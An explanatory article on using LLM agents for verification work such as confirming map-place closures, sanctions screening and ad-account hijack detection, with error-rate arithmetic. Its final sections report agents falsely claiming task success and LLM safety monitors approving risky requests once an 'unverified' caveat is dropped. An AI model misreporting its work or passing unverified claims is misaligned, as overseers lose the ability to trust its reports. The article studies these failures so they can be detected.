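# Replacing manual verification with LLM agents: reliability, human oversight and measured savings

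## What manual verification is and what an agent takes over

In manual verification, an employee compares a claim, such as "this shop has closed" or "this company trades from this address", with evidence and decides whether to accept it. Map companies, banks, online marketplaces and public agencies pay for a great deal of this work, and some now hand part of it to agents. These agents are large language models (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that complete tasks over several steps, choosing and using tools such as web search, databases and images.

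### A report that a café has closed

Suppose a map app user reports that a café has permanently closed, and a human checker at the map company receives the report.

She starts with the place record, the database entry for a shop, office or other location, also called a point of interest (POI). *MAPS* (Ruan, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a system that maintains such records for the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, defines a place by six attributes: name, branch name, location, category, address and phone number. It is easy to pick the wrong record. PPC Land (2026), citing a CBC News story, reported that in July 2026 Google's AI search summary gave a closing date for an Ontario restaurant after confusing it with an Illinois bakery of the same name that really was closing.

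Next she checks the café's website and social media pages, looks at recent street photographs, and perhaps phones the café. A website can stay online for years after a café closes, and shutters may be down in a photograph because it was taken on the café's regular day off or during building work. Ruan and colleagues left closures out of their system for a similar reason. A shop's absence from a single street image does not reliably show that it has closed, and they think several images of the spot from different times are needed. If somebody answers the phone and takes a booking, the report is almost certainly false, but she learns little if nobody answers.

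Evidence often conflicts. Foursquare's *How We Built a Self-Calibrating POI Map* gives the example of a gym that a partner's data feed lists as open and a long-standing volunteer reports as closed. Foursquare, which sells location data, resolves such conflicts with software that keeps a separate trust score for each contributor on each kind of fact. This volunteer has been right about closures 99% of the time and the feed tends to lag, so the software marks the gym as closed. A good human checker also weighs sources by their track record, but without calculating scores. She must also check whether her sources are independent. Place databases copy from one another, an effect Foursquare calls the "digital echo chamber", so three directories that agree may all be repeating the same old mistake.

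She then decides, and the answer is not always yes or no. Google lets users mark a place as temporarily closed, permanently closed, moved, or a duplicate, among other things. If the café has moved two streets away, the report is wrong as worded, but the record still needs a change. If nobody answers the phone and the newest photograph is three years old, her answer should be that she cannot tell.

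Last, she writes down what she found and why she made her decision. The note becomes useful if the owner complains or someone notices that one data feed has been wrong all month. Foursquare keeps a log of accepted edits for every place so that its staff can trace a bad value to its source.

All of this makes up one *verification task*, a check that compares a claim or record with evidence and ends in a decision such as accept, reject, change or cannot tell. Verification tasks are also found outside mapping. In business onboarding, a bank or payment firm checks that a new client exists and is who it says it is. Marketplaces and advertising platforms check sellers and advertisers before letting them reach customers. Compliance reviewers compare a document or product page with a rule, and caseworkers compare an application for a permit or benefit with the conditions for granting it. In these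 settings, the evidence is more likely to be a company register or an identity document than a street photograph.

### The same case with an agent

When an agent gets the café report, software passes the model the report's text, written instructions and a list of tools it may call. The model requests the place records near the address, picks the most likely one and opens the café's website. If the site is down, it searches social media. If it finds a farewell post, it checks the date and whether the post concerns this branch. Once the evidence seems sufficient, it returns a decision with the links attached. An agent chooses each step based on the result of the previous one, whereas a conventional program runs the same checks in the same order on every case.

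MAPS works roughly like this, with tighter rules. It retrieves up to five nearby records, compares them with a street photograph, and calls map, web or image tools only when the evidence is insufficient or contradictory. It identifies the place before considering any of its attributes, and it keeps the evidence for a human reviewer. In one case from the paper, a misread character in a shop's name made the existing record look like a poor match. Two conventional methods, one using fixed rules and the other a trained matching model, recommended creating a new record, which would have been a duplicate. The agent searched the web and the map and linked the photograph to the right record. The researchers picked that case to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how often the extra searching helps.

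Foursquare reports that its first language-model agent, Reprompt, reads websites and social media and needs three separate sources before it accepts a fact. It can act on a phrase like "permanent goodbye" in a post, which the company's older models missed. The three-source rule is less reliable when the sources copy from one another, and web searches tend to return copied data.

The agent takes over the desk work of looking up, searching, comparing and writing up, but it cannot visit a place to check it in person. Kuaishou reports a 76.9% cut in average processing time per image, but it still sends uncertain cases to people, as does Foursquare.

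### Counting the errors

Judging any checker, human or machine, requires *ground truth*, the best available answer to each case. For the café, a visit would provide it. Other claims are harder to check. In *Pinning Down Abuse on Google Maps*, Huang, Grundman and colleagues (2017) studied more than a hundred thousand listings that Google had suspended for abuse, but they could not estimate how many abusive listings Google had missed. Street photographs go out of date and cannot confirm a suite number inside a building. To expose a bogus locksmith, a researcher might have to phone him and hire him.

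When ground truth is available, every decision falls into one of four cells. The counts below are invented and cover 100 reports that a place has permanently closed, excluding any "cannot tell" answers.

| | The place has closed | The place is open |
|---|---|---|
| Checker accepts the report | 36 (correct) | 9 (false approvals) |
| Checker refuses the report | 4 (false rejections) | 51 (correct) |

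A *false approval* accepts a false claim. In this batch, the checker marked nine open businesses as closed. A *false rejection* refuses a true claim, and here it left four closed businesses on the map as open. *Prevalence* is the share of incoming cases that have the problem the checker is looking for. Of the 100 places in this batch, 40 had closed but were still shown as open, so prevalence was 40%. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real problems. The checker flagged 45 places as closed and was right about 36, so its precision was 80%. *Recall* is the share of real problems that the checker flagged. It flagged 36 of the 40 closed places, so its recall was 90%.

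Precision depends heavily on prevalence. If the same checker runs on 1,000 randomly chosen records instead of user reports, and 20 of those businesses have closed, it still catches 90% of the closures, or 18. It also still marks 15% of open businesses as closed (9 out of 60 in the table), which is now 147 out of 980. Precision drops from 80% to 11%, although the checker is no worse. The general formula is precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)), where r is recall, p is prevalence and f is the share of problem-free cases that the checker wrongly flags. Foursquare's scoring accounts for most businesses being open by pulling the software's confidence in a closure back toward the global average when only two contributors have voted for it.

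The two errors also harm different people. When a closed café stays on the map, some would-be customers waste a trip, so the harm is small and spread across many people. When an open café is marked closed, one owner bears most of the harm and may not know why customers aren't coming. WMDT's *Porter Soul Food in Federalsburg Mistakenly Listed as Permanently Closed* (2026) reports that the owner of a restaurant on Maryland's Eastern Shore found out from callers, who told him they had not come because Google listed the place as permanently closed. He could at least correct the listing, because Google lets owners reopen a business that someone has marked closed by mistake.

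In the summer of 2026, Google's AI summary described an Ohio bookseller's open shop as permanently closed. Cleveland Magazine's *Willoughby Bookstore Confronts Google AI Error Claiming It Was Permanently Closed* links the error to a drop in sales. The owner controlled her business profile, but the summary appeared above it, and the error kept disappearing and returning for weeks.

Which error harms a business depends on the claim being checked. Approving a false closure report harms the business it names. With new seller applications, approving a fraudulent one harms customers, while rejecting an honest one turns away a legitimate trader. A checker reviewing these applications flags a problem by refusing the claim, so precision and recall count refusals instead of acceptances.

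### Checks before language models

Companies automated parts of this work long before they had agents. In the mid-2010s Google mailed a postcard with a PIN to the address of each new business listing, and the owner typed the PIN into a web form. Someone claiming an existing listing could get the PIN by automated phone call instead. The listing then went through automatic or human review before Google published it.

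A verification postcard tests whether someone can collect mail at an address, not whether a locksmith works there. Huang and colleagues found that some fraudsters rented boxes at UPS stores and reused one address for tens or hundreds of listings, while others phoned real restaurants and hotels and tricked the staff into reading out the PIN. Google's defences as a whole still kept 84.7% of the abusive registrations it detected from reaching users. Grundman and Thomas (2017), in *New Research*, credit later changes, including a ban on bulk registration at most addresses, with cutting abusive listings by 70% from their peak in June 2015.

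Google also phoned businesses to confirm their names and addresses (Blumenthal, 2010). By March 2020 it was using Duplex, an automated voice system, to ask about changed hours and closures, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google My Business Using Duplex To Call Businesses* (2020). Google's *How AI and imagery build a self-updating map* describes a later process, in which software predicted opening hours from a shop's website, signs in street photographs and the hours of similar shops nearby. Google then asked users and owners to confirm the predictions.

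Crowdsourced edits moved much of the checking to users, which was cheap but easy to abuse. Google at one time labelled a business "reportedly closed" once enough people had said so, and several open businesses were listed as permanently closed, according to Infopackets' *Google Listings Falsely Mark Businesses as 'Closed'*. Foursquare was more careful. Ordinary users proposed edits, ranked "superusers" voted on them, and the threshold for acceptance varied with factors such as the popularity of the place. The volunteers could not keep up, and a backlog of millions of edits built up.

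Baidu Maps, a Chinese mapping service, automated the matching step. Under its manual process, crowdworkers submitted photographs of shopfronts with coordinates, and expert mappers chose the matching record from those nearby. *DuMapper* (Fan, Huang and Wang, 2022) describes the system that began doing the experts' part in June 2018. Like the experts, the original version started with nearby records. It fetched those within a set radius of the photograph, which cut billions of candidates to thousands, then read the shop sign with character recognition and ranked the candidates by how well they matched. A later version is fifty times faster. It converts the sign image and coordinates together into one list of numbers, so that pictures of the same place get similar lists, and looks up the stored record with the most similar list. The most accurate version fetches the ten most similar records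 this way and then ranks them with the original, slower method.

In live use that version matched 90.89% of cases correctly, at about seven a second. Baidu also monitored more than a hundred of its expert mappers for two weeks, and they averaged 94.52% at roughly one case every two and a half minutes. If the experts and the software saw similar photographs, the software made about two-thirds more mistakes per case. The experts were still wrong about once in eighteen cases, which is a good reason not to treat a person's past decision as ground truth. By the end of 2021 DuMapper had run 405 million checks, which Baidu equates to the workload of about 800 experts.

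DuMapper follows a fixed procedure and does not search for more evidence, so it is not an agent in the sense used here. Its task is also narrow, since it only identifies which record a sign belongs to. Fan and colleagues left the deletion of closed places to future work when DuMapper was published at a 2022 conference, and Ruan and colleagues did the same four years later. Cases like the café report are still harder than matching a sign to a record.

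The volume of such work is large. Baidu Maps updated the attributes of 74.5% of its places in 2020. Google Maps users suggested 80 million updates to opening hours, contact details and the like in 2025, and Google blocked 79 million inaccurate or unverified edits that year, according to Samantaray (2026), in *New ways we’re protecting businesses on Maps*. Google does not say whether the 80 million include the blocked edits, so a rejection rate can't be calculated from the two figures. Google also removed more than 13 million fake business profiles in 2025, compared with the 3 million it reported for an earlier year. The rise could reflect more fraud, better detection or both. Software scans the contributions, removes some, and passes others to trained operators and analysts, according to Google's *Maps user-generated content policy*. Since April 2026 the software has included Gemini, Google's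 language model, which screens suggested changes to place names. Google has also begun emailing verified owners about important edits to their profiles so that owners can review the edits before they go live.

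## Dividing the work between the agent and the person

Companies divide the work in three ways, sometimes using more than one at once. In all three, the agent gathers the evidence. A person can then decide every case with the agent's research on screen, or a separate mechanism, such as a set of rules or a weighted vote, can decide from what the agent found. The agent can also decide the cases where its confidence is high and pass the rest to a person (*escalation*).

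### A person answers every question

Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, reviews compliance to find signs of financial crime, and a person makes every decision in these reviews. *Production-grade AI agents for financial compliance*, by Phillippi and Cui, describes the process. Stripe's analysts used to spend up to 80% of their time moving between systems to collect documents, and the company wanted agents to do this instead. It did not give one agent a whole review, because an unconstrained agent would have spent too long on the wrong things and too little time on what the review required.

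Stripe instead split the review into small questions, some of which depend on the answers to earlier ones. In an invented example, a reviewer might first establish what an online shop sells, then whether its website fits that description, then whether its payment volume is plausible for such a business. Later answers never affect earlier questions.

For each question, the agent works in a loop called ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting". The model writes down what information is still missing and requests a tool. The software then pauses the model, runs the tool and inserts the actual result before the model continues. This prevents the model from making up the result of a lookup, although it can still misread a real one.

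The reviewer sees the agent's answer as supplementary information but must answer the question herself. Later questions build on her answer, not the agent's. If the agent mistakes a wine importer for a grocery and she corrects it, the mistake does not carry over into the question about payment volume. Stripe has so far concentrated on questions the agent can research before the review begins, so most of the questions that build on a reviewer's earlier answers are still to come.

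Splitting the review also lets Stripe test the agent one question at a time. Stripe compares the agent's work on a question with human quality standards before any reviewer sees it, and people can keep answering the questions the agent handles badly. Stripe keeps the full log of each agent run for regulators, who can also see that a named employee made the decision.

A person still works through every question, which limits the saving. Stripe reports a 26% cut in median handling time (the time a person spends working on a case) and helpfulness ratings above 96% from its reviewers, but a reviewer can find an answer helpful without knowing whether it is correct. The arrangement protects against the agent's errors only if reviewers check its answers instead of copying them.

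### Rules decide from the agent's evidence

Meta first let its agent decide alone whether attackers had hijacked a business advertising account, then gave the same evidence to a separate set of learned rules. Hijackers can use an account's good reputation to run fraudulent ads. *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (Palma, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

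The task is hard because three kinds of account look alike: *compromised* accounts, which an outsider has taken over; *abusive* accounts, whose rightful owners are breaking the advertising rules; and the accounts of honest businesses that have just started advertising in a new language or country. Meta helps owners recover compromised accounts but penalises the owners of abusive ones, so mistaking a compromised account for an abusive one punishes the victim.

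Meta's agent runs on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast, low-cost Google model from 2025. It follows a checklist that Meta wrote with its own experts, with questions such as whether the ad links to a newly registered domain. It can call 31 tools and take up to 25 steps. Its instructions are to assume an account is not compromised unless the evidence is clear and strong. It gives a verdict and fills in a form, marking each of ten checks as suspicious, normal or inconclusive. The software adds figures directly from the tools, such as how long ago accounts became connected.

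The replacement decision-maker never reads the agent's prose. It works from the form and the figures, using rules that a program learned from accounts the experts had already judged. The program builds each rule by adding one condition at a time and scores each candidate condition by

gain = t × (log₂ s₁ − log₂ s₀),

where s₀ and s₁ are the shares of compromised accounts among those the rule covers before and after the addition, and t is the number of compromised accounts it still covers. Suppose a rule covers 40 compromised accounts and 60 others. If adding "has no earlier advertising history" leaves 30 compromised accounts and 10 others, the share rises from 0.40 to 0.75 and the gain is about 27. A stricter condition that left 5 compromised accounts and no others would gain only about 7. The formula favours rules that stay accurate over many cases. (These counts are invented.)

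A second layer estimates the probability that an account is compromised from how often each rule fires and each raw signal appears among compromised and other accounts. The system flags an account if a rule fires or the probability is high enough, provided the probability also clears a minimum. Palma and colleagues added a third layer to veto or rescue decisions when the evidence was contradictory, but they report that its vetoes and rescues did not change any score.

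The study compared the agent, the rules and a group of outsourced human reviewers on hard cases from Meta's production system. The reviewers had training but were not experts, and Meta's experts supplied the ground truth.

| Who decides | Compromised accounts caught (of 50) | Other accounts wrongly flagged (of 264) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 46 | 138 | 0.250 | 0.920 |
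| Learned rules, using the agent's evidence | 33 | 41 | 0.446 | 0.660 |
| Outsourced human reviewers | 26 | 25 | 0.510 | 0.520 |

Palma and colleagues report a test set of 397 accounts, 60 of them compromised, but their scores for this comparison fit only 314 accounts with 50 compromised, which are the totals in the table. Their discussion also mentions 50 compromised accounts. An appendix covers all 397 accounts, without the human reviewers. There the agent scored 0.248 for precision and 0.917 for recall, against 0.400 and 0.600 for the rules, so the pattern holds but the rules' advantage is smaller.

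Three out of four accounts that the agent flagged were not compromised, even though it was instructed to assume innocence. Of its 138 false alarms, 109 were accounts whose ads had changed in content, language or target country. The agent correctly detected these changes but gave them too much weight. The rules removed 97 of the false alarms but missed 13 hijackings that the agent had caught. Meta would have done better to keep the agent's verdicts if a missed hijacking does more than about seven and a half times (97 ÷ 13) as much harm as a false alarm.

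The study compares the methods using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guesswork and 1 for perfect decisions. The agent scored 0.295, the human reviewers 0.422 and the rules 0.435. The rules' lead over the agent is statistically significant (p = 0.018), but their lead over the reviewers is not (p = 0.881), and the uncertainty is wide enough that either the rules or the reviewers could be clearly better. The rules also had an advantage because they were learned from the same experts' judgments that served as ground truth.

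The reviewers agreed with the experts on 84% of accounts but missed 24 of the 50 hijackings. Clearing all 314 accounts without checking them would also have given 84% agreement, because 264 were not hijacked. When problems are rare, the agreement rate is a very poor measure of whether a checker finds them, and precision and recall are much more informative.

In one case the researchers picked as an illustration, a human reviewer found it reassuring that an established business was paying for the ads and that the web domain was more than a year old. The rules flagged the account because it had no advertising history and had suddenly changed language and country, and the experts agreed with the rules.

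The study gives good reason to take the decision away from this particular agent, but it does not show whether a better agent would need the rules. Palma and colleagues did not test a stronger model, a majority vote over several runs of the same agent, or a second agent checking the first. Those comparisons are difficult because some tools return different results from one day to the next, and Meta had not saved the raw results.

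Measured precision also depends on the mix of cases. On 975 past reviews, about 70% of which involved hijackings, the agent's precision was 0.809, and the rules raised it to 0.951. That set had far more hijackings and included easy cases, so a company that tested only on it would have badly overestimated the agent's performance on hard ones.

In live use, Meta's rules decide cases automatically. Human reviewers see only some managed accounts, where a false alarm would be most damaging. Meta can retrain the rules on new expert judgments within minutes when attackers change tactics, and its experts can read and delete individual rules. People are still essential, but most of their work has moved from deciding cases to labelling examples. An organisation without a supply of expert-labelled cases can't copy this arrangement.

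### A weighted vote decides

Foursquare also separates gathering evidence from making the decision, but it decides by a vote among volunteers, data feeds and AI agents. The vote uses a modified version of Dawid–Skene, a 1979 statistical method for combining answers from people whose reliability is not known in advance.

Suppose the volunteer reports that the café from the earlier example has closed, while a data feed and an AI agent report it as open. The figures below are invented.

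| Contributor | Says "closed" when a place has closed | Says "closed" when a place is open | Vote on the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | 98% | 2% | Closed |
| Data feed | 40% | 2% | Open |
| AI agent | 80% | 10% | Open |

A simple majority vote would mark the café as open. Dawid–Skene instead calculates how likely this combination of votes would be if the café were closed and if it were open. This example assumes that 30% of places with disputed status have closed. If the café has closed, the feed and the agent must both have missed it, which gives 0.30 × 0.98 × 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.0353. If it is open, the volunteer must be wrong, which gives 0.70 × 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.0123. The probability that the café has closed is therefore 0.0353 ÷ (0.0353 + 0.0123), or 74%.

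The volunteer's report outweighs the feed's mainly because an "open" listing from the feed is such weak evidence. The feed is slow to record closures and lists 60% of closed places as open, so it would probably list this place as open whether or not it had closed. When the feed does report a closure, it is usually right, and that report should count for a lot. A single accuracy score per contributor would hide this difference.

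Nobody has to know these percentages at the start. The method starts with a provisional answer for every place, such as the majority vote, and counts how often each contributor agreed with it. It then recalculates the answers from those counts and the counts from the new answers, repeating until the numbers settle. In each count, the café above would count as 0.74 of a closed place and 0.26 of an open one.

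*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the Dawid–Skene method when contributors make different kinds of mistakes. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with three, five or seven voters, in which Dawid–Skene recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than majority voting. The advantage fell to 3.0–3.5 points when no voter was adversarial.

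The calculation multiplies the percentages, which is valid only if the voters make their mistakes independently. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), which uses the method to combine the labels of two language models, states this assumption. Place data often violates it. If the agent read "open" on a directory that copies the feed, the formula counts one source as two, and a few more copies could outvote the volunteer. The GitHub study started its estimates from 400 human-labelled examples, so its percentages depend on more than the voters' agreement with one another.

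Foursquare lowers the trust scores of two sources that reinforce each other's mistakes, but only after a senior volunteer catches them. It also adjusts every contributor's score after each decision, so a contributor who was right loses influence if the vote goes the wrong way. The company therefore treats its senior volunteers' judgments as ground truth for training agents and checking new data feeds.

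Foursquare gives each new feed a baseline score, 60% in its example, then gives the feed more or less weight as it checks the data. Each kind of fact has its own trust score, so the software can accept the opening hours that business owners supply but not necessarily the names, since owners like to add slogans such as "Best Pizza in NY". Volunteers handle cases where trusted sources conflict or a record is too vague to match. For example, a listing for "Starbucks" with no address waits in a queue until a volunteer looks at it. The most senior volunteers can also ban a data agent or undo a series of bad edits.

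Foursquare's Reprompt agent started as an apprentice, with volunteers monitoring every contribution. In about a month it processed nearly 100,000 suggested edits and rose from Level 0 to Level 3 out of 10. Foursquare puts its accuracy at 97% "compared to human verification", but the figure is hard to use because Foursquare does not say how many cases it tested, which facts they concerned or how it chose them. In the earlier example of 1,000 randomly chosen places, 20 of which had closed, a program that always answered "open" would be 98% accurate but would never find a closure.

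### The agent decides and escalates the rest

Kuaishou's MAPS applies high-confidence recommendations to the place database without human review and sends uncertain ones to human reviewers. Cases that skip review are called *auto-cleared*, and their share of all cases is the *automation rate*.

The work starts with a street photograph, often from a dashboard camera. It might show a pharmacy, half of a noodle shop's sign and an advertisement on a bus shelter. Character-recognition software first reads the text. A small vision-language model, which handles both images and text, then corrects the reading, groups words from the same business, discards the advertisement and marks the noodle shop's name as incomplete.

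The agent then compares each business with the nearby records. It treats the software's ranking as a hint and can choose the fourth-ranked record if the other evidence fits that record better. It identifies the matching record before checking attributes, because adding a correct phone number to the wrong shop's record does harm. It judges each attribute on its own evidence.

According to Ruan and colleagues, the agent usually looks for more evidence when several branches with similar names are close together, a sign is incomplete, a name fits but the distance doesn't, or information about the type of business conflicts. The agent then checks a map, looks again at the photograph with a particular record in mind, consults information about business categories, or searches the web for a missing branch name.

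For each business, the agent takes one of four final actions. It can *create* a record, *update* an existing one, *skip* a record that is already correct, or *discard* an observation it can't identify reliably. It can't delete a record, so MAPS can't process the café's closure report.

Ruan and colleagues tested the whole process on 197 photographs, with 315 human-reviewed businesses as the reference. MAPS chose the right action 84.8% of the time, with a match counted as correct only if it was with the right record. The best alternative, which combined MAPS's own decision agent with a general-purpose model for reading the signs, scored 69.6%. The best system without the agent scored 51.9%. With about 300 judgments, chance could shift MAPS's score by roughly four points either way, which is too little to explain its lead.

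Most of the remaining difficulty is in identifying the business. When MAPS and the reviewers agreed that a business already had a record, MAPS handled its attributes correctly 96.4% of the time. This supports identifying the business first and sending doubtful identifications to a person.

The 84.8% success rate covers all recommendations, including those that a person would review in live use. It would be poor for a system that edited the database unsupervised, since about one recommendation in seven would be wrong. To judge the automatic part, Kuaishou would need the error rate among auto-cleared cases, but the paper reports neither that nor the automation rate. The saving in processing time doesn't show how accurate the automatic part is either.

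The same paper offers good evidence for restricting what the agent may do. The researchers gave three versions of the agent the same model, candidate records and sources of evidence. One answered in a single step, one planned its own investigation in a ReAct loop, and one followed the MAPS order, checking identity first and attributes second. On 200 signs from Kuaishou's cameras, the MAPS version scored 0.858 on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 0.752 for the single-step version and 0.706 for the free-planning one. The free-planning version also took about three times as long as the MAPS version.

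Amazon had the same problem when it built agents to check customers and transactions against government sanctions lists. Early versions skipped the address check as unnecessary when two names looked different. A person working through a checklist might do the same, but a supervisor can ask that person why. Amazon now fixes the order of the main steps in software, and the agent that recommends a decision can't start until the agents for names, addresses, entity type and customer documents have all returned results.

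Those agents are the last of three filters. Amazon screens about two billion transactions a day, too many to investigate individually. The first filter compares names and other details loosely to miss as few sanctioned parties as possible, which produces many false matches. Conventional machine-learning models then discard the weak matches. The agents investigate the rest, and any case where their confidence falls below a set threshold goes to a human investigator.

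Amazon reported in November 2025 that the system automates decisions for over 60% of its volume. It says people are needed only in "rare cases", but up to 40% of the volume is not automated, which seems more than rare. On past decisions, the agents reached 96% accuracy, 96% precision and 100% recall, and Amazon says they outperform humans. If people made those past decisions, however, 100% recall means only that the agents found every sanctioned party the investigators had found. Any party that both missed would count as a correct clearance.

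### Which cases suit which arrangement

*Reversibility* is the easiest feature to judge. If an agent enters a wrong phone number, a customer will probably complain, and the map company can restore the old number from its log. A payment that has reached a sanctioned organisation is much harder to recover. Agents can reasonably decide cases alone when errors are easy to reverse, but a person should normally decide when an error would be permanent.

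Someone has to notice an error before it can be reversed, so a wrongly recorded closure is hard to reverse in practice, even though the database entry looks easy to change.

The *harm from an error* often depends on which decision was wrong, and an organisation can divide the work accordingly. A map company might let the agent reject a report that a café has closed if the café has just taken a booking by phone, but require a person to approve any closure. Harm can also vary between accounts, as a false alarm does more damage to Meta's managed accounts than to others. If the balance of harms changes, an organisation that uses rules or a weighted vote can adjust a threshold instead of rewriting the agent's instructions, which the agent might not follow.

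Amazon's system makes most decisions automatically, even though missing a sanctioned party can bring heavy penalties. Many false matches are easy to dismiss, for instance when the listed party is a company and the customer is an individual. Automation is still possible when errors have serious consequences, but it needs stronger evidence that it works. Agreement with past decisions is weak evidence when those decisions may have missed the cases that matter.

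The division of work also depends on the *quality of the evidence*. An agent can close a case alone when several independent and recent sources agree. When sources conflict but have known track records, a weighted vote or learned rules will usually combine them more consistently than an agent's judgment, as Meta found. If the evidence is missing, a person has to phone the café or walk past it.

These features can vary within a single case, so the agent and a person can split the work on it. For example, a café's website may clearly show its new phone number, while the only evidence that it has moved to another street is one blurred photograph. The agent could update the number immediately and leave the address to a person.

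## How agents get checks wrong

An agent's mistakes can start in the evidence it finds or in its account of its own work, and people with something to gain can deliberately cause either kind. An operator who knows what to look for can find traces of most of these failures in the case file or the log of the agent's tool calls.

### Old evidence and the wrong place

A café's website rarely shows when the owner last updated it, so an agent can easily copy opening hours that are two years out of date. An agent may also rely on old facts its model learned in training, since it can often answer a question before it searches. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested agents with an otherwise normal search tool whose results left out every page supporting the correct answer. Every model did worse with this tool than with no search, and all scored below 10%. The paper concludes that agents use search largely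 to confirm answers they already have. The result also suggests the opposite weakness, since the agents abandoned correct answers when the search returned nothing useful.

An operator can catch stale evidence by requiring a date for every item in the file and rechecking decisions based only on old items.

Evidence can also be recent and correct but concern a different place. Ruan and colleagues measured the steps of identification separately, using F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Their system scored 0.741 for reading shop names in dashcam photographs. The agent scored 0.860 for picking the right record or recognising a new business when given signs that people had already checked. A conventional matching model, the kind that recommended a duplicate record after one misread character, scored 0.476 on the same signs.

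Location doesn't always identify the right shop. MAPS uses the camera's position in place of the shop's, and in 17% of confirmed matches the two were more than 50 metres apart. On a street with two branches of the same chain, that gap could lead to a match with the wrong branch. Two nearby records with the same phone number are probably duplicates, and a sudden rise in the share of cases where the agent creates a new record is worth investigating.

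### Silence read as closure

If an agent finds no recent posts, reviews or photographs of a café, it may report that the café has closed. That conclusion is sound only if the agent checked sources that would show recent activity if the café were open.

*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of when missing evidence justifies answering "no". It has 2,500 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair ask the same question and give the same facts, none of which supports a "yes". In one case the source is complete, so the right answer is "no". In the other it is partial, or complete only for something narrower than the question, so the right answer is "unknown". For example, an official index of every title at a conference can establish that no paper there had a certain phrase in its title, but the top twenty search results can't.

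With a plain prompt, Qwen3.5-9B answered "no" in 37% of cases where it should have answered "unknown", Claude Haiku 4.5 in 41% and Gemma-4-12B in 76%. Explaining the rule in the prompt cut these rates to 27%, 13% and 45%. Also asking Qwen to check its own answer cut its rate to 9%, but it then answered "unknown" in 42% of cases where "no" was correct. All three are small models, so larger ones may do better.

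The models did worst when a source had no wording such as "partial list" and only its type showed that it was incomplete. Across four prompts, no model recognised more than 28% of these cases. Place checks are often like this, because a page of search results doesn't list what it leaves out.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) recommends that software record the status of every required piece of evidence: found, searched for without a match, lookup failed, or stale. A failed lookup never counts as a "no", and an empty result counts as one only if the source covers the subject well enough. One of its examples is a system that reports "no outage" because it can't reach the monitoring data.

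A reported closure is suspect without positive evidence, such as a farewell post or a new tenant. A jump in reported closures on a day when a data service was down is even more suspect.

### One source counted several times

Copied pages can satisfy a three-source rule, and they can also change the result of a weighted vote. In the earlier invented café vote, the probability that the café had closed was 74%. If the software also counts three directories that copy the feed, and gives each the feed's track record, each copy multiplies the odds of closure by 0.60 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.61, and the probability falls to 40%. The café then stays on the map, even though the copies add no new evidence.

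Copies tend to share mistakes, so the same misspelt street or disconnected phone number on several sites suggests a common origin. If directories copy an error from a map company's record, an agent checking that record may later treat the directories as confirmation. Counting all pages with the same origin as one source prevents this, but only when the agent can establish the origin.

### Reporting work that did not happen

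Sometimes an agent reports that it has completed a task when it hasn't. Advani (2026) calls this *false success* in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. He studied 9,876 recorded runs by eight models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Software judged success from the final state of the database, regardless of what the agent had written.

The agents failed in 1,730 runs. In the last message, the agent claimed success in 616 of these runs (36%) and admitted failure or handed over the task in 44%. The rest were unclear. Advani sorted the messages by searching for typical phrases, and a manual check of 200 messages agreed with the sorting in 91.5% of cases.

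Among failed runs, the share that ended in a false claim of success was 13% for GPT-5.2, 30–35% for two Claude models, 40–50% for the Gemini models and GLM-5, and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. The Qwen model wrote out long reasoning before answering, but tended to use it to justify why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. False claims of success occurred in about 6% of all runs, and in 10% of runs in the airline and retail tasks.

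In the telecom tasks, only 3% of failures ended in a false claim. The simulated customer in these tasks could check the result independently, which may explain the low rate, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis because he had only one such set of tasks.

A second test used older models that had to record "success" or "fail" in a database. In 76% of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, the agent recorded success. Typically, these agents had read a lot of data but never made the required change. The equivalent in a place check is a note that the agent consulted the company register when the tool log contains no such lookup. Software can compare the note with the log.

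Many companies would have a second model read the transcript and judge whether the first finished its task. Advani tried five models with several prompts and scored them on how often they ranked a randomly chosen false claim of success as more suspicious than a true one. Guessing scores 0.5, and the best judge scored 0.64. Giving the judges the full task specification did not help, because they rated runs as complete when the closing message sounded confident. A simple classifier trained on the wording of earlier runs scored 0.83 on new tasks.

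Advani also reports that when each method flagged 10% of cases, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's cases but nearly half of the judge's. When half of all cases are false successes, a method that flags 10% of cases can find at most about a fifth of the false successes. The ranking scores don't depend on this mix, and they still clearly favour the classifier. However, the classifier needs examples from the kind of task it will check. When it was trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, its score fell to about 0.7, and 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind brought it back to around 0.8.

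### A claim that loses its "unverified" label

When several agents work on a case, each passes its findings to the next as text, often shortened. The first might note that an applicant says she trades from an address and that nobody has checked this. The second shortens the note to "trades from this address", and the third approves the application.

Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, measured the effect of removing the caveat. Hu wrote 40 requests that would be fine with proper authorisation but risky without it, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a company dashboard. Eleven models, acting as safety monitors, read each request with a short note and approved or refused it. Only the note varied. The table gives approval rates for five of the monitors.

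| Monitor | No claim of authorisation | Claim marked "unverified" | Same claim, unmarked | Claim marked "verified" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first four monitors treated an unmarked claim almost exactly like a verified one. The label had no effect on Mistral-7B. The unmarked note also left out who had made the claim, so the missing label may not explain the whole change.

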